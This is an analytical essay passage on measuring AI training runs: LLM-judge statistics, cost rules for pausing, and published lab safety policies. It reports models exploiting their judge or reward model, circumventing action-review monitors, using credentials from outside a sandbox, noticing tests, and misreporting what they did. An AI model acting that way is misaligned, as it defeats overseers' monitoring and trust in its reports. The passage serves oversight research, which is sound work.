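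A judge may grade some kinds of question much better than others. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) handle this by dividing the data into groups and choosing how many labels to collect for each. Suppose the tax questions fall into two equally common groups, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. Splitting 1,000 labels equally gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. Giving five-sixths of them to the group with more variable errors lowers it to 0.9.

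The developer also has to know whether the judge catches rare defects. In an example from Jarmak, a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so one missed defect changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling 40 defects would reduce this to 2.5 points, but the developer would have to reweight the results before calculating an overall average.

Prediction-powered inference is least useful when the model has learned to exploit the judge. If the trusted labels are a fresh random sample of current answers, the estimate stays correct on average, but the judge's scores add little precision. With a correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.7, combining the scores with 1,000 labels gives only the precision of about 1,040 labels alone. If the developer also fixes λ at 1 and the judge's changes vary as much as the advisers', the standard error rises to 1.6 points, compared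 with 1.2 points from the labels alone.

Old labels are more dangerous. Suppose the advisers would find a 3-point loss at the current checkpoint, but the judge's scores show a 5-point gain. If the developer corrects the judge with labels from checkpoint 1, before the model learned the exploit, the estimate stays near +5 and the interval may exclude any loss. The developer therefore has to collect new labels and recalculate ρ at every checkpoint. Using the reward model itself as the judge is the worst choice, because training pushes the model toward the reward model's errors.

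### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Grading 3,000 more answers may take days, and the developer has to decide what to do with the run in the meantime. The case for continuing is that most checkpoints are healthy, the developer can go back to a saved one, and idle machines are expensive. A company that pauses can also fall behind its competitors. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it fell behind in this way when it suspended training of its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

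The case for pausing is that a diverged run wastes computation and may do damage that no saved checkpoint can reverse. Let p be the probability of harmful divergence, D the cost of pausing until the evidence arrives, and H the damage from continuing until then if the run has diverged. Continuing costs p × H on average, so pausing is cheaper when

p > D/H

Suppose a pause costs $10,000.

| Situation | p | H | Average cost of continuing | Cheaper choice |
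|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only computation at risk, no expected gain | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | Continue |
| Only computation at risk, but healthy checkpoints usually gain 2 points | 25% | $100,000 | $25,000 | Pause |
| The model could damage outside systems | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | Stop provisionally |

The estimates of p and H in the bottom row would be rough guesses, but the decision doesn't require accurate ones. At a probability of 5%, stopping is cheaper whenever the possible damage exceeds $200,000. Stating a test that would lift the provisional stop matters more than refining these estimates, because without one the run ends up abandoned without anyone having decided to abandon it.

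Slowing down works by reducing H, the possible damage. If cutting off internet access lowers H from $10 million to $150,000 and costs $2,000 in slower work, continuing under that restriction costs $9,500 on average, including the $2,000. That is slightly less than the cost of a pause. The calculation fails if the model can get around the restriction.

The alarm threshold should also depend on the action the alarm triggers. In the tax example, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a 3-point loss 79% of the time with 1,000 questions, compared with 36% at the stricter level. Suppose a missed divergence costs $100,000 and 5% of checkpoints diverge. If a false alarm only leads to a $10,000 pause, misses and false alarms cost about $1,500 per checkpoint with the 5% test and $3,200 with the stricter one. If a false alarm means abandoning a run worth $200,000, they cost about $10,500 and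 $3,700. A developer can therefore pause a run on weak evidence but require strong evidence to abandon it.

### What developers have published

Company safety policies already apply during training. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as at deployment, for systems that reach the "Critical" capability level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes company policies that call for evaluations during training and set conditions for halting development. These conditions concern dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards rather than divergence between the proxy and the target, which is about whether training is producing the intended behavior.

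OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) comes closer to that. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the checks. Developers should track whether models recognize that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. Live monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches most misaligned actions, and an alert should be able to pause the affected run automatically. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists further requirements, including recorded dissents, approval by senior leaders and the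 ability to return to an earlier state. Neither gives a recall figure, a sample size or a permitted false alarm rate.

OpenAI had already published a rule that makes an unresolved alert a reason to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This lax threshold is sensible because a pause does much less harm than a security breach. But the rule applies only after an alert, so it gives no guidance on how to interpret the absence of one. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computation it covers.

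In the same month, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it collected evidence from smaller ones, although small runs may not show a problem that appears only at scale.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before each new stage and stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back. According to thezvi's post, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, that model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done and at staying within the scope of its task.

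OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes the practice closest to checkpoint monitoring. During reinforcement learning, the company tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behavior at different training steps, and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The post warns that monitors can miss misbehavior and that rare failures may take long observation to find, but it gives no sample sizes, intervals or error rates. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, even a monitor that never misses one would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

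Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra never tried to circumvent the system that reviews its actions, compared with a 5% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks gave the model a reason to try. The upper limit on the true rate is about 0.006% if all 54,000 did, and 3% if only 100 did.

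Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The article gives no confidence intervals. If each model attempted about 1,800 independent scenarios once, the improvement on Mythos 5.1 is about 17 standard errors, and the 95% interval for the difference from Opus 5.5 runs from about −1.4 to +1.0 points. The ranking of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is therefore unresolved. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and more scenarios of the same kind would not remove any bias that this causes.

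Some decisions have no stated margin. In the biological-risk assessment of the same model, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The exact 95% interval for that share runs from 54% to 96%. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the next biological threshold, but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have crossed it.

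Claims that nothing has changed also need a margin. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Without a stated margin, "similarly" may mean only that OpenAI didn't detect a decline.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without resolving whether one measured decline was real. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, the model seemed to pretend to be human and give overconfident answers more often than before. OpenAI suspected that the measurement produced more false positives for the new model than for the old one, and planned to investigate. thezvi argues that a developer without time to check a flawed alignment evaluation has to assume the worst until it has checked. The expected-loss calculation supports this when the possible harm is severe. If the harm is mild, the calculation may justify release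 while the developer checks, provided that the developer reports the result as unresolved.

Outside assessors may make such reporting more common. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four organizations to examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use. One, Apollo Research, will examine training checkpoints and data to assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. It plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.
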